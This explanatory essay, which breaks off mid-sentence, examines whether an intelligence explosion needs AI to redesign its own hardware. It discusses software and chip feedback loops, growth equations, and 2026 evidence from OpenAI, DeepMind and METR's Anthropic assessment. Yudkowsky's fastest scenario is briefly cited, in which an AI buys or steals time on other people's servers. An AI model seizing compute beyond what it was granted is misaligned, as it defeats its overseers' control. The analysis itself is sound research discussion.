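# Does an intelligence explosion require an AI to redesign its own hardware, and how hard is a physical task such as tennis?

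## What is the argument that an AI must redesign its own hardware?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design machines better than people do. Human intelligence would then fall far behind, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

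Good wrote of "machines" without distinguishing the program from the hardware it runs on, and much of the later disagreement depends on that distinction. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observed that an AI could use its intelligence to get larger or faster hardware, or better algorithms. In his fastest scenario, the AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, so its first gains don't have to wait for new chip factories. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists half a dozen possible routes, from tools for making faster chips to an AI that adjusts its own internal settings. A single program rewriting itself is only one of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes Good's idea as feedback in technological development, to which AI systems, people, automated tests and computing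 equipment can all contribute.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often ask whether AI systems could build better chips fast enough to drive such rapid progress. A stronger form of the objection is that an AI would have to redesign the hardware it runs on, and that this takes skill in the physical world, which AI has been slow to acquire.

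### Compute and the three loops

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as a process with two inputs. One is cognitive labour, the thinking done by people or AI systems. The other is research compute, the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI. A cleverer AI immediately adds cognitive labour, but the number of chips stays the same.

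Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways better AI could lead to further improvements in AI. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software, which runs on the same chips and then writes even better software. "Software" here includes training methods, training data and improvements that engineers add to a model after training. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months.

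In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more capable AI. This requires automating the research at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print the circuits. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of new chips, which takes many months.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which make more chips. The loop includes mining and transporting the raw materials, and building and running the factories. A new factory takes years to build. Ord gives an even wider range of times, from seconds for an AI to improve the supporting code around a model to decades for developing a successor to the ultraviolet printing process used to make today's most advanced chips.

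These loops can run at the same time, and Forethought expects them to start in the order given here, with software first. The objection is to an explosion that runs on the software loop alone. Whether that loop can speed up by itself is partly a mathematical question about how much each round of research contributes to the next.

### What co-design means

Hardware-software co-design means designing a machine and its programs together so that each suits the other. A familiar example is the graphics chip, which engineers built to draw video games by doing the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, also repeat simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet used graphics chips to recognise objects in photographs. Tim Dettmers, a professor known for work on making AI models run efficiently,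 writes in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that AlexNet was possible only because its developers had written one of the first programs for doing this arithmetic across several graphics chips.

After that, chip makers and programmers each adapted to the other's work. Chip makers added faster memory and circuits for multiplying whole grids of numbers, which is most of what a network does. They also shortened the numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, because networks still work with rough arithmetic and short numbers take less time to move. Programmers reshaped their networks to suit the chips. FlashAttention, a method for a central calculation in language models, reorders the steps so that the chip uses its slower memory less often.

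Designing hardware and software together predates its use in AI. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) cites IBM's Stretch, an early supercomputer whose hardware engineers and programmers worked together from the beginning. Stretch failed commercially, partly because developing everything at once was so complicated. A later success was Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a neural network chip designed alongside the company's TensorFlow software. When running neural networks, it did 30 to 80 times as much computation per watt as ordinary processors of its day.

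For an AI, "general" co-design would mean being able to redesign its own programs together with whatever equipment it depends on. That could mean quite different jobs.

The AI might redesign its chips by producing a new circuit design and matching software, and a human company could manufacture the chips. Forethought classes this design work as virtual because most of it happens on a computer, but adds that hardware experiments still have to take place in the physical world.

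Or the AI might redesign the factories that make the chips, including their machinery and supply lines. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes the extreme case, "self-sufficient AI", in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* It combines AI systems with factories, mines, chip plants and robots, and can keep expanding without any human labour, mental or physical. It would have to dig up quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips.

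Redesigning hardware can also mean redesigning the robot body an AI acts through, while the chips it computes on may stay the same. A longer arm swings a racket faster but puts more strain on the shoulder motor, so the arm and the program that controls it have to change together. An AI could be excellent at this kind of design and know nothing about chip design, or the reverse. How much physical skill an AI needs to "redesign its own hardware" therefore depends heavily on which of these jobs the phrase refers to.

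### The objection in four premises

No single critic sets out the whole argument. What follows is a reconstruction, which joins points that different people have made separately.

1. Lasting improvement in AI needs better hardware, or more of it.
2. Better hardware needs one system that is able to redesign chips and programs together.
3. Redesigning chips and programs together needs competence in the physical world.
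4. Competence in the physical world is hard to get.

Conclusion: an intelligence explosion must wait until AI has that competence.

Dettmers firmly supports premise 1. Dettmers argues that computation is physical, since a chip has to move data from memory to the place where it does the arithmetic, and memory already takes up almost all of a modern chip's area. On this account, graphics chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018, and manufacturers have since relied on one-off gains, such as the shorter numbers, that are nearly used up. Dettmers also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to meet AI's growing needs, and once they stop doing so, even a superintelligence would run short of resources. Yudkowsky set out a similar argument in 2013 as the case for an "intelligence fizzle", without endorsing it.

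Dettmers's conclusion, however, is more pessimistic than the reconstruction's. If chips cannot get much better, even skilled redesign will not help, and the explosion never comes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a milder version of premise 1, in which AI software may keep improving while the physical infrastructure to run it falls behind. One of its illustrations assumes that going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes a hundred times more compute, and that the available compute grows by about a quarter each year. With no spare capacity at the start, that step would take around twenty years. The inputs are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism, so the twenty years is not a forecast.

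The case for premise 2 rests on the history of co-design, the practice of designing hardware and software together. For decades programmers could leave the hardware alone because Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made their programs faster anyway. Yazdanbakhsh argues that those gains have shrunk to small increments and that further progress has to come from co-design. A new chip takes two to three years to develop, while AI algorithms can change within weeks or months, so chip designers have to guess which programs people will be running when the chip is ready. The computer scientist Sara Hooker also describes a "hardware lottery," in which a research idea may beat a better one because it suits existing chips. An AI that could rewrite only its programs would still have to favor ideas that suit those chips. Premise 2's requirement that one system design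 both hardware and software comes from the objection, not from Yazdanbakhsh, who has teams of human specialists in mind.

The idea behind premise 3 is that once a chip has been designed, somebody still has to make it, test it, find out why it overheats, and install thousands of copies. If people keep doing this work, every round of improvement has to wait for them. A defender of the objection would say that a process with years between its steps is not an explosion.

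As for premise 4, even writers who take an intelligence explosion seriously grant that robots have lagged. Forethought calls robotics a relatively slow area of AI. *The Industrial Explosion*, also from Forethought, roughly estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while robot technology probably takes one to four years to double. Robots lag partly because they lack training data. Office work produces documents and meeting notes that an AI can learn from, but someone has to pay to record how a person tightens a bolt. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner expects robots to collect the missing data, but Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* asks where those robots would come from. Dettmers agrees that physical data cost too much, but also believes that robots have already solved most problems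 in controlled settings such as fully automated factories. That belief fits poorly with premise 4, because chip plants are among the most controlled workplaces.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, an intelligence explosion depends on AI acquiring physical skill. Only premise 4 implies that this will take a long time.

### Why tennis is a useful test

Premise 4 is also the easiest to check by experiment, provided the task is hard in the right way. Tennis has several advantages as a test.

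Tennis is fast. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) describes LATENT, a system used to train a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot, to play rallies against a person. The paper reports that the incoming ball reached peak speeds above 15 metres per second. At a constant 15 metres per second, a ball would travel the length of a tennis court, just under 24 metres, in about 1.6 seconds. In that time a player has to judge where the ball is going, get there and swing. A tennis robot can't think for an extra minute to get a better result, as a chatbot sometimes can, because it will miss the ball if its racket arrives even a tenth of a second late.

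Tennis also involves the whole body. Unlike a robot arm on a bench, which can be very precise without having to stay upright, a humanoid has to keep its balance while it runs, stops, turns its trunk and strikes the ball, and the swing itself pushes it off balance.

Tennis is also easy to score, because the ball lands in or out and anyone can count the strokes in a rally. Housework is harder to score. Dettmers would rather spend a few minutes folding laundry without creases than have a robot do a mediocre job, but how many creases make a job mediocre is a matter of taste. A tennis robot can also be ranked against human players, from beginners to professionals.

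Tennis tests quick, forceful movement under time pressure, which is a large part of physical skill but not all of it. The court is flat and always the same size, and the game requires little finger dexterity, so a robot could play well and still be useless at threading a cable through a machine.

In these experiments, a policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn reward become more likely. A tennis robot might earn reward for each ball it returns and lose some for falling over. Because untrained robots fall often and are expensive, engineers usually do most of the training in simulation, a computer model of the robot, ball and court in which thousands of copies can train at once. A policy often plays worse on the real robot than in simulation, a loss that engineers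 call the sim-to-real gap.

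## Can an AI keep getting better on the chips it already has?

Premise 1 of the objection is that lasting improvement in AI needs better hardware, or more of it. The cleanest test would be to freeze the world's stock of AI chips once AI systems could do all AI research, then see whether AI kept improving. Nobody can run that test, but Forethought's report on automated AI research examines the case theoretically, holding hardware constant to assess whether AI systems could keep accelerating progress by improving software alone. In reality, hardware would improve too, so an intelligence explosion is, if anything, more likely than this analysis implies.

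### What counts as software progress

Forethought counts nearly everything except the chips as software. This includes training methods, training data, and a network's architecture (how its parts connect). It also includes what engineers add after the main training: further training for a particular role, better prompts, and "scaffolding", the code around a model that lets it use a web browser or pass work between several copies of itself.

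A "reasoning model" uses extra compute at run time to work through a problem at length before it answers, and it often does better the longer it works. The technique is software, but each answer takes more chip time, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips gets better answers but fewer of them.

Some software improvements let an AI do the same job with less compute, and others let it do something new. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a gain in efficiency, while GPT-4 was a gain in capability. Forethought thinks new capabilities have mattered more, but they are very hard to measure. Efficiency is easier to measure, by comparing how much compute it takes to reach the same level of performance in different years. The estimates of efficiency gains that Forethought collects, several of them from OpenAI, vary widely.

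| What became more efficient | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Running image-recognition networks, 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Training image-recognition networks, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training a system to play Go | 4 months |
| Training a system to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (plausibly 5 to 14) |
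| Cost of running language models of equal ability, since November 2021 | 3.6 months |

The translation and game figures come from rougher analyses over shorter periods. The 3.6 months for running costs is too short because it partly reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. The 8 months for training language models is too long because it leaves out improvements that engineers add after training, and just one of these can help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute in a particular domain. Forethought chooses a figure in between, about six months, for both training and running.

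At that pace, a fixed set of chips would do four times as much AI work after one year and sixteen times as much after two. But not all software improves this fast. A survey of algorithms of all kinds, which Forethought uses as an outside check, found that close to half of the algorithm families had barely improved in decades.

Much of the gain in AI has come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. The models were tiny by commercial standards and the tests fairly easy, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. If it does, an AI confined to its existing chips would have to keep finding better data as well as better algorithms.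 It could filter old text or write new text without new hardware, but some of the past gain came from collecting more of the internet, which an AI can't do through reasoning alone.

### The growth equation

Once AI does the research, progress depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

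Forethought illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At the start the chips can run one researcher, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes 50% more papers than the last (two, three, then four and a half), they last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

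An equation from the economics of growth expresses the same contest:

dS/dt = k · S^(1−β) · L^λ

S is the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. L is research labour, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

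Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = k · L^λ / S^β

With a fixed number of researchers, L stays the same while S rises, so growth slows. Each doubling of software divides the growth rate by 2^β, so a field has to keep hiring to maintain a steady pace.

Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L, and absorbing the constant of proportion into k, leaves:

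growth rate = k · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If β is larger, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the software keeps doubling at regular intervals. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to software research, and the dividing line is r = 1.

People can also estimate this ratio, r, before AI takes over the research, because it is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The case λ = 1 shows why. If we add up the original equation over time, we find that S^β rises in proportion to all the research done so far, so S rises in proportion to that total raised to the power 1/β. Doubling the total therefore makes S double 1/β times, and 1/β is r in this case.

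If λ = 1 and r = 2, then β = 0.5 and the growth rate is proportional to the square root of S. Each doubling of software makes growth 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 4.2 months. With the same λ but r = 0.5, β is 2 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the second takes a year.

| Doubling | Months at r = 2 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.5 |
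|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 6 | 24 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 6 | 48 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 6 | 96 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 16.9 | 30 | 186 |

At r = 2, the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes about 0.707 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20.5 months. Software would be about a thousand times better after 19.8 months, and according to the equation, infinitely many more doublings would follow in the remaining three weeks.

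That can't happen on real chips, because a chip performs a finite number of operations each second and any useful thinking takes some operations. A given set of chips therefore has a best possible program. As software approaches that limit, further improvements become scarce, β rises, r drops below 1 and the curve flattens. Forethought accepts that physical limits would end the acceleration but says it is tremendously uncertain how far above the first fully automated researchers those limits lie. Training time would limit the acceleration sooner, since a new model currently takes about three months to train. By the fourth doubling in the example, software would have to double in less time than that, so training would have to get faster.

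λ changes the timetable but not whether r is above the threshold. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the limit moves from about 20 months to about 38.

### How large is r?

To estimate r, a researcher needs to know how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every 9 months while the total research ever done takes 12.6 months to double, r is 12.6 ÷ 9, or 1.4.

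That is the central estimate for computer vision from Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI, and it is the main figure Forethought relies on. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data favour acceleration but don't rule out a fizzle. Epoch's preliminary work suggests that r is as high or higher for language models, which matter more here. Its central estimates in other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic puzzles. Forethought gives these less weight because they are further from the leading edge of AI.

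Forethought has several doubts about the vision estimate. It measures research by counting researchers, which is inaccurate if their average quality changed over the period. It also uses the efficiency of training a network, whereas the equation needs the efficiency of running one, which determines how many AI researchers can run on the chips. On the other hand, the true r could be higher than the measured one, because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities, and a laboratory can use more efficient training to build a larger and more capable model.

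The historical comparison is also flawed because those vision researchers had more and faster chips to run experiments on each year. Some of the progress we attribute to the number of researchers may have come from the chips, and an AI working with fixed hardware wouldn't get that help.

Research labour would jump suddenly before r had any effect. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy, so the chips that trained it can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Forethought expects that figure to reach many millions within a few years. It roughly estimates that the extra labour could cut the doubling time for software from six months to one or two. The jump would be smaller if the first AI researchers thought slowly. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand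 people.

Even if progress fizzles out after a jump like that, the gains could be dramatic. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That adds up to about a thirtyfold improvement in just under a year, which Forethought very roughly compares to what leading systems now gain in a year from software, better chips and higher spending together. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Premise 1 is better supported as a claim about the long run, because with r below 1, progress on fixed chips eventually becomes very slow, but perhaps only after AI has become far more capable than it was when people stopped doing the research.

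### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky posed the question behind r in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself, how much intelligence does it gain, and is that enough to make a larger improvement next time?

Yudkowsky's case that the returns are good rests partly on human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped enlarging them if the extra intelligence had brought less and less benefit. The difference between an ape's mind and a human's is enormous, although evolution only made undirected changes to the same basic design. He also notes that science and technology have advanced quickly while the brains doing the research stayed much the same. In the notation above, people have raised S without improving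 the quality of each unit of L. An AI that improved the researcher as well as the technology would add a feedback that human history has never had.

The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and returned to it in a 2014 essay, *I Still Don't Get Foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden AI takeoff). Hanson thinks innovation comes mostly from many small improvements, made in many places and spread as people copy, sell and borrow them, and rarely from a few great insights. He sees intelligence in the same way, as a large collection of useful skills and knowledge that no single discovery could provide. On this view, a project that improved its own AI would still depend on everyone else's improvements, so it would be unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

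*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* fits Hanson's picture quite well. The training recipes Patel and Han tested were bundles of publicly known adjustments, and the text collections were public too, so the gains didn't require a secret breakthrough.

But improvements can still come faster and faster even if each one is small and widely shared. The growth equation treats progress as a smooth series of small steps, and Forethought says its argument needs no sudden leap. If a thousand minor improvements make AI researchers productive enough to find the next thousand sooner, r is above 1. Hanson's objection is much stronger against the idea that one laboratory, or one machine, would get far ahead of everyone else. It also matters early on, when a laboratory's own AI does only a small part of the research the laboratory benefits from, so speeding up that part adds little to the total.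 Hanson himself accepts that growth could be fast, and has forecast an economy that doubles about once a month after computers begin to run copies of human brains.

### Google DeepMind in October and November 2026

By 2026, AI was doing enough research at the leading companies for people to look for a self-improvement loop in the companies' records, but they disagreed about what they found. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report on automated AI research by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who see AI's growing part in the work as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

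Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supported both camps within two months. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process from an idea to a finished model. AI can make coding much faster without speeding up that process if the delays are elsewhere. The report also found that AI was automating some parts of the research, with people still involved.

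On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article defines this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. Under that definition, his remark and the October finding can both be true, because AI could be a large part of how DeepMind now works without having made the whole process much faster by October. The laboratory had also released more models by the time Kavukcuoglu spoke. But his interview remark came with no measurement that separates AI's help from the effect of added chips, so it is weaker evidence than the October finding.

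### OpenAI's loss curve

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and "perplexity" expresses the same quantity on another scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published numbers from OpenAI's internal record and proposed perplexity as a measure that different companies could share. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that most of what modern AI can do comes from this one process of learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

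The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of the models' perplexity in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

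Loss falls when a company finds better methods or data, but also when it trains a bigger model on more chips, so a sharp bend in the loss curve is not yet evidence for the software loop. The bend also looks sharp partly because the curve was nearly flat before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and that the large improvement began with GPT-5.3.

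In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have helped. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved those problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that it had not yet put into a large training run. An OpenAI executive had described the model released around the time of the break in similar terms. gw treats this as the default explanation, not a certain one, and that seems right. A backlog produces one steep drop, whereas the software loop should keep producing improvements after the backlog has gone.

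The measurement may also be flawed. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which can shift the scores, and the sample of code was small. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it.

Loss also misses a good deal of software progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published its loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores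 were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This isn't quite a case of better software on the same hardware, since reinforcement learning takes compute and o3 uses more of it on every answer.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to separate the effect of software from that of chips. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. The team tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the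 current acceleration, although other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025.

If that is right, software can speed up progress without a matching speed-up in chips. But this doesn't refute premise 1, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing. METR claims only that this growth hadn't sped up enough to explain the change.

The central estimate is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives it as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the most important reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says most of the evidence its team found most informative was redacted.

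Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping if METR's estimate is correct. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by its software efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute half of the yearly growth. If compute keeps growing as before and total growth doubles, software's contribution has to triple. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

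Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone brings a smaller gain. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, which means setting λ to one half in the growth equation. Labour then has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or between 4 and 9 times. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, and allowing for this raises the figure to around 10. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's figure would be quite different under other assumptions about compute.

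*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses another of METR's conclusions, that the team saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This matters more for r than the doubling does, because a company that gives its researchers a powerful new tool will speed up once even if r is well below 1.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes the case for a one-off change in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. On a public index of capability, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited the earlier change to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough at the time. So nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning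 later than OpenAI did. METR attributes most of the present pace to AI, but its reasons are redacted.

Future scores should help settle this. nostalgebraist describes both companies' progress as roughly a straight line before the change and a steeper one after it. If a late but ordinary improvement in training caused the change at Anthropic, its scores would stay on the new line. If AI is now doing most of the research and r is above 1, the line should keep getting steeper, even in a year when the company adds chips no faster than before.

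## Would a fixed supply of chips stop research from speeding up?

In the previous section's growth equation, researchers are the only input to research. But testing a new training method also requires chips, because someone has to train a model with it and see whether the model improves. If a million automated researchers were added but the number of chips stayed the same, they would have plenty of ideas but would have to wait a very long time to test them. This is the best defence of premise 1, that lasting improvement in AI depends on hardware.

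Experiments already use most of the chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. Automated researchers also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Some models of an intelligence explosion omit this competition for chips. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers, so it does not cover a shortage of compute for experiments or training.

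### How far thinking can replace chips

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, an equation that gives the output from two inputs:

Y = [αC^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, here the speed at which software improves. C is the compute available for experiments and L is cognitive labour, human or AI. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other.

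The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), expresses the same thing as ρ on a more convenient scale:

σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A company that wants the same output as cheaply as possible will then use σ% more compute per worker. A high σ means the two inputs can easily replace each other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like cars and drivers, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to output.

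Set α at 0.5 and today's compute and labour both at 1, so that output is 1 as well. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and with compute held at 1 the equation becomes:

Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L)

With a hundred times the labour, Y is 1.98. As L grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and Y approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so unlimited labour, however clever, would at most double the speed of research. At σ = 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the same calculation gives a limit of 0.5^(−5), or 32.

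At σ = 1, ρ is 0 and the equation would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches 0 it becomes Y = C^α · L^(1−α). In this case, output has no ceiling as labour grows, even with C fixed. With α at 0.5 and C at 1, output is the square root of labour, so a million times the labour gives a thousand times the output.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
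|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,500 | none |

Once research speed reaches the ceiling of 32, software can't keep improving 32 times as fast forever, because ideas still get harder to find. When research output stops rising, each doubling of software takes longer than the last. If σ is below 1 and only labour increases, the software loop must eventually slow down, whatever the value of r, the returns to software research.

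Even σ = 1 makes an explosion harder to get. Labour then counts only to the power 1−α, where α is compute's share in producing results, so r multiplied by 1−α has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate α from OpenAI's budget, since compute's share of research spending should equal α if markets are competitive. They put α at about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns to a third of r. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so the effective returns are between 0.4 and about 0.6, well below 1. If σ is above 1, this reduction doesn't apply in the long run.

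### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

Researchers at Epoch quantified the objection using a value of σ from American manufacturing, about 0.7. At that value, software progress would always be less than six times as fast as it is today, and Epoch argued that the loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient.

Tom Davidson answered them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues, in part, that factory data should not be extrapolated so far. The ratio of workers to machines in those studies typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. The studies also measured the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every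 researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a sixfold speed-up would by itself reach the maximum gain that the factory figure allows.

Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because industries reorganise their work around whatever input has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise theirs in days or weeks. They might learn to rely on small experiments, stop failing ones early, or improve a model's scaffolding, which takes much less compute than training. On this view, a shortage of chips stops progress only if it blocks every way of making progress.

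Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement, based partly on asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited thinking, and a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The choice of σ within this range makes little difference at first. A hundred times the labour speeds up research by a factor of 6 to 10, while a million times the labour speeds it up by a factor of 24 to 1,000. Davidson therefore expects a compute shortage to matter mainly in the late stages, and gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) will grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

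The equation treats compute and labour alike, so a low σ limits the value of extra compute as well as extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least a millionfold in ten years. At σ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in compute with the same staff would only have doubled research output. Companies hired more people, but far too few to match the growth in compute, and they still want more chips. So raw compute and labour can't be that hard to substitute for each other, unless the amount of compute each experiment needs was also rising.

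### Two measurements, two answers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in AI companies instead of factories. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of compute and staff as the prices of the two changed:

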